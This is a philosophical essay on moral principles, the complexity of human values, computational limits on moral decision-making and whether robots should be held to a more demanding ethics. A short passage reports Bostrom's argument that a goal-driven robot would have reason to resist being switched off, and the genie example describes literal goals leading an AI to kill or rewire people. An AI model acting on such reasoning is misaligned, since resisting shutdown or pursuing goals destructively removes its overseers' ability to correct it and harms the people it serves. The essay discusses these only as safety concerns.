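Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the most prominent, think that even Ross relied too much on principles. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes them as holding that no finite number of principles would be enough. Their main argument is that a fact which is a reason for an act in one case can be a reason against it in another, or no reason at all. The fact that an act would give someone pleasure usually counts in its favour, but if a man tortures a cat for fun, his pleasure seems to make the act worse. If I borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to give it back to you, but perhaps not if I find out that you stole it.

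One reply is to describe the reason more fully. I have reason to return a book to its owner, and when I learn that you are not the owner, that reason has not changed, because it was never a reason to give the book to you. Dancy rejects this way of enlarging reasons, and other philosophers have worried that if a reason includes enough of the circumstances, the same reason will seldom occur twice. That worry seems minor in the book example, where we only had to add the word "owner", but it is more serious in the cat example, because people disagree about what to add.

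Even if reasons change direction, they might do so according to a rule. Berker gives a mathematical example, though for another purpose: take two whole numbers, add them if both are even, and otherwise multiply them. A 2 gives 6 when paired with a 4 and 10 when paired with a 5, but the same rule covers every pair. Kant arguably treated happiness in the same way, as a reason to act only when a person can pursue it without violating the moral law. Dancy has replied that if reasons vary with context, any principle that fitted them all would be a "cosmic accident". But whether it would be an accident depends on why reasons vary, and in the game of Cheat, there can be a good explanation for why a reason disappears.

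Berker objects that particularists cannot explain what they mean by a reason. In Newton's physics, the pull of one body on another depends only on their masses and the distance between them, and we add up the separate pulls to find the total. Suppose instead that the pull between two bodies could vanish or reverse whenever a third one moved, and that no formula related the separate pulls to the total. It would no longer be clear what we meant by saying that one body pulled another. Similarly, if any fact can count for or against an act depending on everything else, and no formula leads from the reasons to the verdict, it is unclear what we mean by calling a fact a reason. The objection damages the particularists' argument more than their conclusion. Berker suggests that they might do better to state their view without talking about reasons.

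### Judging without principles

John McDowell bases his doubts about moral principles on how good people know what to do on a given occasion. In a 1979 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that they know because they see situations in a distinctive way, not because they apply universal principles. A nurse who knows when to give a patient bad news, but cannot say how she knows, seems to fit this description. However, even if good judges do without principles, it does not follow that there are none. Most of us can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and grammar may still have rules.

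McDowell also drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following to argue that nobody's grasp of a concept consists entirely in knowing rules for it. If he was right, this is true of "chair" as well as "cruel", so morality would be uncodifiable, but no more so than our use of everyday concepts.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept that a consideration may count for an act in one case and against an act in another, but they object to the claim that right acts share no pattern that we could describe without moral words. A child learns the word "right" from a limited number of examples, then applies it to new cases much as other people do. If the examples had nothing in common, she would have nothing to carry over, and her agreement with other people would be a mystery. So there must be a pattern for her to learn, even if nobody can put it into words.

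This is a strong argument against the idea that moral verdicts follow no pattern, but it does not show that the pattern is short. Human brains are finite, so whatever the child has learned must have a finite description, but that description might have millions of entries. A particularist could also suggest that right acts are like jokes. Perhaps all that jokes have in common is that they amuse people like us, and a child learns to recognise them by coming to share our sense of humour. Tsu concludes in *Shapelessness and predication* that the case against patternless morality is not compelling and that particularism remains a live option. The argument from learning also covers only the kinds of case that people have learned to judge. If there are moral truths about situations unlike any we have met, our agreement about familiar situations does not show that those truths follow the same pattern.

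### The case for a simple theory

Berker compares philosophers who look for a single moral principle with physicists. In the twentieth century, physicists found that electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force were two aspects of one force, and many now hope to unify the rest. Henry Sidgwick had a similar ambition for ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *William David Ross* quotes Sidgwick's remark that "the philosopher seeks unity of principle", even where this means revising common sense.

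One reason to seek a simple moral theory is that it can explain more. A utilitarian can use the premise that well-being matters to explain why a promise to do something wicked does not bind, why a promise to a friend who has forgotten it matters less, and why it matters that people generally keep their word. A list of duties might give the same verdicts without showing how they are connected.

Another reason is that exceptions are easy to add. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* mentions someone who defends the principle that killing is wrong by adding "except in self-defence". That exception is reasonable, but if we may add one whenever a case conflicts with our principle, no case can count against the principle and we are no longer testing it. A good exception helps to explain other cases. If killing in self-defence is permissible because an attacker loses his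 claim not to be harmed, it should be impermissible to kill a bystander to escape, as most people think it is.

Complicated verdicts are also poor evidence of a complicated principle. A program of a few lines can print the digits of pi indefinitely, and someone who saw only the digits would find no pattern in them. Similarly, a one-line moral theory could require different things of people in slightly different circumstances, simply because the circumstances have different effects.

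Ross knew that utilitarianism was simpler than his own view, but he answered that it is more important for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple. By the facts he meant our firmest moral convictions, which he regarded as knowledge. Sidgwick was more willing to correct them. The more often such convictions are wrong, the more simplicity should count in choosing between the two views. Similarly, someone who draws a line through a set of measurements will follow every bump if the instrument is perfect, but will draw a smooth curve if it is poor, because most of the bumps are then errors. Our intuitions about how much we must give away are probably unreliable, since we stand to gain from them. The conviction that a promise counts for something seems more reliable, because people often hold it even when it works against their interests.

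### Hidden length

Pruss (2019), in *Ethics and complexity*, doubts that the full set of rules for human behaviour is short. He points out that the official rule book of USA Fencing has more than 200 pages, and that human life is more complex than a fencing competition. He also thinks attempts at a brief rule have failed so far, because both Kant's theory and utilitarianism give wrong answers. The fencing comparison gives his doubt less support than it seems to, because many rules of a sport settle matters that somebody had to settle one way or another, and a short aim, such as a safe and fair contest, could explain why most of them exist.

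Pruss still hopes for principles that unify ethics without generating every rule by themselves. One such principle, "love everyone", is short, but love takes different forms for a brother, a colleague and a stranger, and working out which form fits whom requires many further moral judgments. The first commenter on his post suggested "Do the right thing!" This principle is certainly true and has no exceptions, but explaining what "right" means would bring back all the complexity. A short theory is simple only if we can also explain its terms briefly.

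This raises a problem for the theory that has seemed simplest so far. "Maximize well-being" takes one line to state, but a full account of what makes a life go well might be long.

### Why human values may be complex

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) argues that human values are complex and hard to specify. It asks what goals people could safely give to an extremely powerful AI, and begins by imagining a genie that will return in fifty years and demand a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce literally throughout the universe forever. If we ask it to maximize pleasure, it may fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each having the same pleasant experience again and again. If we ask it to minimize human suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone. If we ask it to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it may alter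 our brains so that we want only to lie on the ground. A strict rule about keeping promises also goes wrong, because it could forbid someone on the way to a lunch appointment to stop and save the victim of a car crash.

Muehlhauser and Helm also draw on psychology to argue that we have no direct access to many of our own desires. In one experiment, men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. Few of the men noticed, and the rest gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, such as liking the smile of a woman who was not smiling. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite studies in which a smell in the room affected people's moral judgments, though psychologists have had trouble repeating some findings of this sort.

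Their last evidence comes from neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. The brain appears to value things in at least two ways. One is a habit of repeating whatever brought a reward before, and the other depends on a mental picture of the goal. The value of an object may also be a sum over its separate properties, and it shifts with the point of comparison, such as whether the person thinks they already own it.

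The genie seems to support Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion better than the scientific findings do, although they present the findings as potentially stronger evidence. The men in the experiment did not know why they had chosen a face, but their reason could still have been very simple. Complicated machinery can also do a simple job, as a pocket calculator does when it adds two numbers. Muehlhauser and Helm even suggest that each person's goal-directed system may contain a consistent set of values that habit keeps from showing in their behaviour. The genie's results are stronger evidence because we can see what each one lacks. A universe of identical pleasant moments contains no friendship, knowledge or variety, and most people care about all three. A convinced hedonist will reply that we should not care about them, so the case depends on our intuitions, just as Ross's promise did.

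### From complex values to a complex morality

Even if human values are complex, it does not follow that morality is. That inference depends on what morality is grounded in, a question Muehlhauser and Helm deliberately leave aside.

Ross believed that moral truths do not depend on what anyone wants or approves of, and compared them to the axioms of geometry. If he was right, the complexity of our values would show only that we are poor at detecting moral truths. People's untrained expectations about moving objects are also muddled, even though Newton's laws are short. Someone who takes this view could even treat the complexity of our values as a reason to distrust them, since much of it probably comes from accidents of evolution and upbringing. But the moral truth could still be complicated on this view, as it is in Ross's own theory.

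One of Pruss's readers argued that the moral rules must be very complex because a messy evolutionary process produced our minds. This argument has real force if what is right depends instead on human attitudes, but it is not decisive, because the attitudes that matter may be those we would have if we knew more and had thought harder. Muehlhauser and Helm favour a theory of this kind and say that such values might be simpler than our present ones. They ask whether a person who could choose her own preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream. She might keep that preference or even acquire new ones, and nobody has done the reflection that would show whether our values would become simpler.

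A short principle can also refer to complicated values. A waiter who gives each guest what they ordered follows a simple rule, even if the orders fill three pages. "Give people what they want" is similar, and a preference utilitarian, who measures outcomes by how far people's desires are satisfied, could say that all the complexity is in the desires. But the genie that rewired our brains also followed this rule. To rule that out, we might count only the desires people have now, but then we would ignore anything they later come to care about for good reasons. We would need another clause to allow for that, and then a way of telling good reasons from tampering. The principle might still be fairly short, but it would be longer than "Give people what they want."

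### How sure to be of any theory

All this makes it reasonable to take seriously the possibility that the moral truth is complicated. It does not follow that we should prefer complicated theories, because we can know that the truth is complicated without knowing how. Suppose we become 90 per cent sure that the truth has at least twenty independent clauses. The shorter theories together then have a probability of at most 10 per cent. The 90 per cent is divided among all the theories with twenty clauses or more. If there are a million of these and we have no reason to favour any, each has a probability of less than one in a million. A one-line theory to which we give 2 per cent is then far more probable than any of the long theories, though it is still very probably false.

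A longer theory also has more places where it can be wrong. If each clause of a theory has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others, a theory with twenty clauses has about a 36 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and one with a hundred clauses has less than a 1 per cent chance. A long theory may be a better approximation than a short one and still be less likely to be exactly right.

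So utilitarians cannot dismiss the complexity of value, but it does not by itself establish any list their critics favour. The critics need evidence for each complication. If someone wrote a set of clauses about promises to fit fifty cases, and it also gave convincing answers in fifty new ones, that would be a good reason to prefer it to a simpler rule that failed in half of them. Ross thought that his duties were self-evident and needed no such support. He may well have been closer to the truth than the utilitarians were, but he did not claim that his list was complete or final, and anyone who finds it convincing should still expect it to leave something out.

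## How hard moral problems are to compute

Machines can face cognitive burden too. The warden of the nature reserve would need about 110 years to read his table of policies for 20 species, while a computer that read a billion lines a second would finish in under four seconds. With 40 species, the same computer would need about 385 years. Computer scientists study how the work a problem takes grows with its size, and for many problems it seems to grow too fast for any machine.

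### Choosing relief projects

Suppose a charity director has a list of possible relief projects and wants to fund the combination that does the most good. Suppose also that she has all the relevant facts, so that we can set aside the epistemic burden. If every project costs the same and their benefits are independent, she can rank them by benefit and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Doubling the list roughly doubles her work.

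In practice, costs differ and benefits overlap. Two wells in one village do less than twice as much good as one, so ranking the projects separately no longer guarantees the best result. The safest method is to go through every combination, discard those she cannot afford and compare the rest. With 30 projects there are 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take about 34 years to check at one a second. With 60 projects, a computer that checked a billion combinations a second would still take about 37 years. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, makes the same calculation for a salad bar, where two delicious ingredients may be disgusting together. His preprint mistakenly gives the second figure as 37 billion years, which is the time needed at one combination a second.

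The table shows how many options the director has to check.

| Projects on the list | Fund one | Fund one or two | Fund any combination | Fund any combination, in any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 1,073,741,823 | About 7 × 10^32 |
| 60 | 60 | 1,830 | About 10^18 | About 2 × 10^82 |

Order matters if, for example, repairing a road before sending the lorries does more good than repairing it afterwards. When the director may fund only one or two projects, the number of options grows polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of the number of projects on the list. When she may fund any combination, it grows exponentially, doubling with each new project. In that case, a computer a thousand times faster could deal with only about ten more projects in the same time.

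A problem is conventionally called tractable if some method always solves it in polynomial time. Having many possible combinations does not prove that a problem is intractable, because there may be a way to avoid checking them all. Independent projects can be combined in as many ways as overlapping ones, but the director only has to rank the independent projects to choose among them.

Computer scientists instead show that a problem is hard by comparing it with others. Suppose the director asks whether any ten projects would together reach every village. If someone names ten that would, she can quickly check that they cover every village. Yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are this easy to check form a class called NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most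 computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it. They write this belief as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

The difficulty of the director's problem also depends on how she describes the benefits to the machine. If she gives it a table with the value of every combination, it only has to read the table once, so the work is proportional to the table's length. But a table for 60 projects would need about a billion billion entries. If she lists the villages that each project would reach, the description is short but finding the best combination is NP-hard. In some of Stenseke's examples the machine instead consults an oracle, an imaginary device that gives the value of one combination at a time. If those values follow no pattern, no method can be sure of finding the best combination without checking every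 one, even if P = NP.

Some problems are undecidable, which is worse than intractable, because no method gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Suppose each project runs on software that orders supplies, and the director wants a test that determines, for any program and any data, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such test exists. If it did, someone could write a program that applied the test to itself and then did the opposite of the test's result, so the test would be wrong about that program.

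### Consequences, rules and learning

In a 2024 journal article, Stenseke asks which moral problems a computer could solve efficiently, whereas philosophers who discuss machine ethics often ask whether a machine could have free will or consciousness. He takes particular problems from each family of moral theories and concentrates on how long a computer would need, in the worst case, to find an exact solution.

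For consequentialism, Stenseke begins with a machine that has an oracle for the value of every plan, but even this machine faces the exponential growth in the table. A real machine has no oracle and must work out what its acts would cause. One common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. In Stenseke's example, the network starts with whether it is a public holiday and whether it is raining, and ends with whom a runaway trolley will hit. It contains only eight yes-or-no facts, so a computer could handle it instantly. But for networks of any size and shape, calculating the exact probability of an outcome is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. The calculation is easy if the causes form a simple chain, but a designer who assumes that they do may get a fast machine that predicts the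 effects of its acts incorrectly.

Planning is harder still when the world keeps changing and the machine can observe only part of it. If it has to plan for an unlimited future, finding the best plan is undecidable. Stenseke illustrates a related problem with a kindergarten that has more children than babysitters. A child whom nobody is watching may get up to something new, so the manager has to keep deciding where to send the babysitters. In the general form of this problem, even finding out whether the best schedule would achieve anything is intractable, so no fast method can guarantee a result within a fixed percentage of the best.

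Many people expect duty-based ethics to be easier because computers are good at following rules, and there is some evidence for this. Stenseke cites Lindner and colleagues, who found that checking a plan against simple duties takes time proportional to the size of the problem, while the utilitarian check is intractable. However, a rule such as "if X, do Y" is quick to apply only if the machine can recognise X and if Y is always the right response. A self-driving car can treat "do not harm others" largely as an instruction to avoid collisions, but a robot in a classroom could harm a child in countless ways, and the easiest way for it to obey the rule would be to do nothing.

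Stenseke also examines the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we would like them to treat us. If an agent consults only her own preferences, she needs to check each possible act once against each preference. But then a judge who would hate prison should never send anyone there. If the judge consults everybody's preferences, and eight billion people have five preferences each, choosing between two acts takes 80 billion checks. A computer doing a billion checks a second would finish in 80 seconds. Finding out what eight billion people prefer would take far longer, so the burden here is mainly epistemic.

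It is harder to find rules that would be best for everybody if everybody followed them. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each person, such that nobody would gain by changing only their own. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. If people can follow shared signals, as drivers do at traffic lights, a computer can find a stable arrangement quickly, but finding the best one is usually still NP-hard.

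A machine could also reason about its duties in a formal logic, but the more the logic can express, the harder the reasoning tends to be. In ordinary first-order logic, which has words for "all" and "some", no method can decide for every formula whether it is valid. Stenseke mentions one logic of permissions and obligations that is tractable, but only because it can express so little.

He also sees a problem in the meaning of words like "generous", which both describe and praise an act. He considers a sceptical response based on Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, which implies that no single test can answer a non-trivial question about what programs compute for every possible program. He suggests by analogy that no moral language can be decidable while people disagree about what moral words mean. The analogy is weak because the theorem concerns a single question asked about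 every program, whereas two people who mean different things by "generous" are asking different questions, and a computer might answer both easily.

Virtue ethics is difficult to analyse in this way because it is about a person's whole character. Stenseke therefore concentrates on learning from experience, an ability that any virtuous agent needs. In his example, a program forecasts sun or rain on three successive days. There are eight possible sequences, and if all are equally likely, every forecasting method will be wrong half the time on average. A learner can do better only if the world has some pattern and the learner's assumptions suit it.

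With suitable assumptions, learning can take remarkably few examples. Suppose a machine is choosing among N possible rules for telling which acts are courageous, and one of them is correct. If it picks a rule that fits all its examples, the number it needs is

(1/ε) × ln(N/δ),

where ε is the error rate we will tolerate, δ is the chance we will accept of exceeding it, and ln is the natural logarithm. With a million rules and both ε and δ set at 5 per cent, it needs about 337 examples. With a million million rules it needs about 613. But finding a rule that fits them can itself be NP-hard, and the formula assumes that somebody has labelled the examples correctly and that the machine will meet similar cases later. Stenseke thinks justifying such assumptions is the real difficulty for moral learning. He also admits that large neural networks learn better in practice than existing theory can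 explain.

### How much a perfect machine's impossibility rules out

Stenseke concludes from these results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". If a perfect machine must quickly find exactly the right act in every case, he is very probably right. No machine could solve the undecidable problems, whatever it was made of, and none could solve the NP-hard ones quickly in every case unless P = NP. But a machine can be very useful without being perfect in this sense, and he advises developers to aim for the best they can get with limited resources.

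A problem is intractable if every fast method fails on some cases, even if those cases are rare. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 William Cook and his colleagues proved that a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible. Other problems seem to be hard in almost every case, and banks rely on some of these to keep payments secret. We can't tell from Stenseke's results which kind a moral machine would usually have to solve. He notes that size matters, since a machine with four possible actions has only 15 combinations to compare.

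The charity's director may also settle for a good combination that is not the best. Suppose she can fund ten of 60 projects, all of which cost the same. An extra project never does harm, and the projects' benefits may overlap but don't reinforce one another. She could then choose, at each step, the project that adds most to those she already has, which would take only 555 assessments.

Choosing this way guarantees her at least about 63 per cent of the best possible total. At any stage, adding all k projects in the best set would close the gap between her total so far and the best total. Because benefits do not reinforce one another, at least one of those projects would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and she always picks a project that adds at least as much. Each pick therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, so after k picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best total, which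 is always less than 37 per cent.

She will often do better. Suppose one project would reach six northern villages, another six southern villages, and a third four from each group. If she can fund two, she will take the third project first because it reaches the most villages, eight. Either of the others will then add two, for a total of ten instead of the possible twelve. Even without finding the best pair, she can tell that she is at most two villages short of it, because the only project left would add just two.

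This guarantee no longer holds when projects reinforce one another. A water pump and a generator may be worthless separately but do 100 units of good together. A director who chose one project at a time would pass over both and fund blankets worth one unit. She could avoid this mistake by treating the pump and generator as a single project, but she would have to know that they belong together, and there may be many larger groups like this.

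Stenseke also raises a moral difficulty with approximation. If the best plan is worth 100 and an approximate one is worth 50, someone has to decide whether 50 is close enough, and mathematics can't settle that. When the best plan would save 1,000 lives, a method guaranteed to achieve 63 per cent of the best result could still allow about 370 avoidable deaths. That is a good reason to look for better methods when so much is at stake, but not a reason to prefer a human director, who would probably use a rougher method.

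### The limits people share

These results hold whatever a computer is made of, so they also apply to people if human thinking is a form of computation. Anyone who argues that it isn't, and that people can do better, would need to show a person who reliably finds the best of a billion billion combinations. In experiments that Stenseke cites, people playing strategic games reasoned only about one and a half steps, on average, into what the other players expected of them.

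People might escape the limits by not attempting the calculation. Stenseke agrees that it would be odd to imagine people searching through every plan, and mentions emotions, guilt and shame among the things they rely on instead. These may well lead people to good decisions quickly, but machines can use shortcuts too, and neither shortcuts nor feelings guarantee the best result. To compare people with machines, we have to look at how well each does on the cases they actually face.

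Limited powers can even be an advantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither cheats than if both do. If perfectly rational players know they will play exactly 100 rounds, they will cheat in the last, so they have no reason to cooperate in the 99th, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can be stable if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

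Stenseke bases a more general claim, the Moral Tractability Thesis, on human limits. The thesis is that computational tractability constrains moral behaviour, problem-solving and thought, given some reasonable model of human moral thinking. He extends it from a similar thesis in cognitive science, which rules out theories of the mind that would require people to do intractable calculations.

He does not think this limits people to problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A calculation may be feasible if the work grows explosively only with some feature of the problem that stays small. Suppose the charity's 60 projects lie in 12 districts, with five equally costly projects in each, and overlap only within a district. The director has to assess just 32 combinations per district, including funding nothing there, or 384 in all. She can then divide the budget among the districts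 with simple arithmetic.

Stenseke suggests that psychologists could use the thesis to rule out accounts of moral judgment that no brain could carry out. This seems sensible, though he acknowledges that there is no agreed computational model of the brain, so for now it is a working assumption. He also hopes to identify the moral guidance that would give the best results with an agent's limited time, memory and knowledge. The director would then look for the best method available to her and stop judging herself by a search she could never finish.

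The thesis is also meant to help us judge people who act badly. If a reasonably competent person could have solved the problem, we may hold them responsible, and if not, they may have lacked time or information. The distinction is fair, but complexity theory is too coarse to draw it. Choosing among five overlapping projects is an intractable kind of problem, but this instance has only 31 combinations. Adding up a long column of figures is tractable, but no one could do it while escaping from a burning building. To decide whether to blame someone, we need to know how large their problem was and how long they had to solve it.

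Stenseke thinks that a moral theory that aims to guide people should not require them to solve intractable problems, and that a theory that does so needs revising. Consequentialists who separate the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure can accept this requirement for the procedure alone.

### A drone that might never decide

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws a stronger conclusion from the halting problem. He argues that machines that infer their moral principles from examples of human behaviour cannot be moral agents. In his view, a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, in time to act on it, and no machine of this kind can be guaranteed to do this.

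Passamonti imagines a military drone with commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It has locked on to an air base when civilians suddenly gather there, perhaps because the enemy is using them as human shields. The drone must decide whether to abort, and if it never finishes calculating, it will carry out the strike by default. We might want a separate "Moral Checking Machine" to tell us in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. He says that Turing's result makes such a machine impossible, whereas a human operator in the same position would always decide, even if only to continue.

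But Turing proved only that no single test works for every program. Engineers can often prove that a particular program will finish, and they can write it so that the proof is easy. A program that goes once through a fixed list of a thousand items will stop. So will an ordinary neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers, even if nobody understands what the layers have learned. If a system might otherwise run forever, its designers can limit the number of steps. Passamonti concedes that the drone may well reach many of its decisions, but he treats the lack of a universal guarantee as a reason to deny that it is a moral agent.

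The drone's engineers could also set a timer that aborts the strike unless the program has approved it within two seconds. The danger in the story comes from designing the drone to kill people if the program does nothing. Passamonti could answer that a timer is not a moral decision, but an officer who resolves beforehand never to fire when in doubt has made one, and we don't think less of her for sticking to it under pressure. Her rule and the timer might save the same people. The drone also needs an answer within seconds, so a program that was certain to stop after a hundred years would be useless to it. The halting problem is about whether a program ever stops, however long that takes.

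The comparison with the human operator is no more convincing. People sometimes freeze, and nobody could guarantee that a given officer would decide before the missile landed. If moral agents had to be certain to reach a decision in all circumstances, no human would be a moral agent either.

Passamonti has a stronger argument when he says that people cannot inspect the principles a machine has learned from examples, and so cannot tell how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. That is a serious worry about an armed drone, and it would be just as serious if the drone always answered within a second, because its answers could still be wrong.

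### The best answer and the duty to find it

If consequentialism is true, some combination of projects is the right one to fund, or several are equally good, even if nobody can find out which. The proof that the best combination is hard to find relies on this, because a search can be called difficult only if something would count as finding what we were looking for.

NP-hardness alone never shows that the director cannot do what consequentialism requires of her today, so it is not enough to support the argument from "ought implies can" that nobody has a duty to fund a combination that nobody can find. Complexity results are about general methods for an unlimited supply of problems, while a duty applies on a particular occasion. For any one list of 60 projects, a very short program prints the names of the best ones, though we may not know which program it is. Someone who thinks that ignorance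 cancels duties may still conclude that the director has no duty here, but on that view she would also have none if the problem were easy and she merely lacked the facts.

Intractability doesn't help us much to choose between moral theories either, since Stenseke finds it in every family of theories. He warns that comparing consequentialism with duty-based ethics in this way can be misleading, because the result depends so much on which version of each is compared. A short list of prohibitions would be easy to obey, and an empty list would be easiest, but nobody takes that as a reason to think that everything is permitted.

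The intractability of exact compliance might matter more to someone who thinks people construct morality to live together, since a code that nobody could follow would not serve that purpose. That person might prefer to require only 70 per cent of the possible good. But for the director, this would hardly be easier than doing the best. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee more than about 63 per cent in every case where she must choose a fixed number of projects that reach overlapping groups of villages. Her duty would thus become intractable if it were raised from 60 per cent to 70 per cent. It is hard to believe that this difference affects how many villages she ought to help.

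## Whether machines should be held to a more demanding ethics

A computer may be no better than the charity's director at finding the best combination of projects, but it has no free time or salary to give up and no friends who need its time. Many objections to demanding moral theories concern what people would lose by following them, so a theory that is too demanding for the teacher might suit a machine.

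Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, was early to suggest that machines could be held to a more demanding ethics. He conceded that few people live as moral saints, but wrote that "a robot could." He imagined a government or a rich philanthropist building thousands of such robots and releasing them to help people.

### The argument for robot saints

Gips did not set out his reasoning in steps, but the argument seems to need these:

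1. People may do less than the most good only because doing the most good would burden them too much.
2. It would burden them because they have interests, get tired and have lives of their own.
3. We can build machines of which none of this is true.
4. So these machines ought always to do the most good.

Holding machines to a more demanding ethics does not require a separate morality for them. Suppose a nurse could stay four hours after her shift to turn patients who would otherwise get bedsores. She would lose 10 units of well-being and they would gain 30. Under Scheffler's proposal that agents may multiply their own interests by five, her loss counts as 50, which outweighs the patients' gain, so she may go home. A robot with no interests would lose nothing by staying, so the same rule requires it to stay.

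Gips gives a formula that makes the point more general. Consequentialists, he says, rank outcomes by

∑ wᵢpᵢ,

where pᵢ is how well person i fares and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everybody else 0. An altruist gives himself 0 and other people positive weights, and a utilitarian weights everyone equally. If a robot's own p is always zero, its weight makes no difference. An altruistic robot that weighted other people equally would then agree with a utilitarian robot about everything, while an egoistic one would have no reason to prefer any outcome to any other.

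But it is doubtful that the burden is the only reason people may do less. The father who saved his daughter instead of two strangers seemed to be permitted to because of what he owed her, not because leaving her would have been hard. A rescue robot has no daughter, so it should presumably save the two strangers. But a machine can have a special role even if it has no interests. If the father had bought a robot to look after his daughter, and she had learned to rely on it, it is less clear that the robot should leave her to drown to save the strangers.

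### What a machine might lose

Scholars disagree about how much machines gain from lacking human weaknesses. In Martinho and colleagues' *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*, researchers who had published on ethics ranked 45 statements from −5 to +5, and their answers fell into five broad perspectives. One statement was that machines will be better moral agents than humans because they are not subject to "irrationality, seduction, or emotional turmoil". It scored +4 in one perspective, −3 in two, −1 in a fourth and 0 in the last.

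A machine without selfish desires may still act like a selfish one. Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any final goal gives an intelligent system reason to preserve itself and to keep that goal unchanged. A robot whose only goal was to turn patients would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off. That reason would not entitle it to time off, since even strict consequentialism lets the teacher keep what she needs to stay fit to teach. But it shows that a lack of self-interest is not enough to make a machine safe. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, note that people can give a machine incentives to cooperate only while they are more powerful than it is. To be safe, a machine strong enough to impose its preferences would have to want what humanity wants for its own sake.

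Grau (2010), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, thinks that whether a robot has projects of its own is largely up to its designers. Williams's complaint about integrity therefore has little force for a robot built without such projects. Gips wanted robots to be more like our equals and dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require obedience to humans, as "laws for slaves". Grau answers that we may have a duty not to make robots so much like us. If we gave a robot the kind of self that can ask whether its life is meaningful, and then required it to sacrifice that life to impartial calculation, we might wrong it by creating it.

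If the care home's robot had interests, the argument for holding it to a stricter standard than the nurse would fail. A robot that suffered as much as she did would also be permitted to stop. A small chance of suffering would make little difference here, because a 1 per cent chance of losing 10 units, multiplied by five, counts for only half a unit against the patients' 30.

It would be harder to know what to do about a robot whose interests were very unlike ours. In his blog post *How robots and monsters might break* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel observes that our moral systems assume a community of individuals who remain distinct from one another and have roughly equal capacities. He cites Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which enjoys cookies so much more than anyone else that a pleasure-maximizer would give it all of them. If the robot enjoyed electricity that much, a demanding theory would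 require the patients to make sacrifices for the robot. And if the home ran a thousand identical copies of it, we might not know whether to count one interest in resting or a thousand.

### Who pays for an impartial machine

Suppose the teacher buys a robot that gives private lessons and earns 1,100 pounds a month. If the robot sends the money to a charity, it loses nothing, but the teacher loses 1,100 pounds. As Sobel argued about Joe and Sally, a loss can matter morally even when it falls on someone other than the agent. If morality does not require the teacher to give 1,100 pounds, it is hard to see why it should require her robot to give the money for her. If morality does require it, the duty was already hers and does not depend on the robot's lack of interests.

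Grau similarly separates objections to utilitarianism that concern the agent from those that concern the people the agent affects. Designers can remove an agent's inner conflict, but a robot surgeon that cut up one patient to save five would violate that patient's rights just as a human surgeon would. Grau therefore rejects utilitarian principles for robots that deal with people, though he thinks they might suit dealings among robots that could feel but had no individual identity.

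Self-driving cars raise this problem more practically. *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics* (Della Foresta, 2020) describes a car carrying five people that is about to be hit on a crowded motorway. It can escape only if the car beside it, which carries one person, drives itself off the road. The two cars communicate, and the second sacrifices its passenger because both are consequentialist. Della Foresta argues that consequentialism suits machines because it gives them a single answer they can compute. He also observes that manufacturers might find it easier to sell cars that always protect their occupants, in which case the five would be harmed. Neither car has anything to lose, but the second car's passenger may die without being asked.

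Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan (2016), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, investigated whether people would accept this, using six online surveys with a total of 1,928 people in the United States. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a later survey, only 23 per cent approved when the sacrifice would save just one pedestrian. In another, 259 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car, with an average of 50 for one that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member for the greater good. When asked about government regulation, people rated their likelihood of buying a car at 59 if it was unregulated and 21 if the law required it to minimise deaths.

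In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions through a website that showed visitors unavoidable crashes. Visitors strongly preferred to spare more lives, but only slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. In *Human Decision-Making Biases in the Moral Dilemmas of Autonomous Vehicles*, Darius-Aurel Frank and colleagues (2019) reported seven studies in which people who took the passenger's perspective tended to become more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, while those who took the pedestrian's perspective tended to become less willing.

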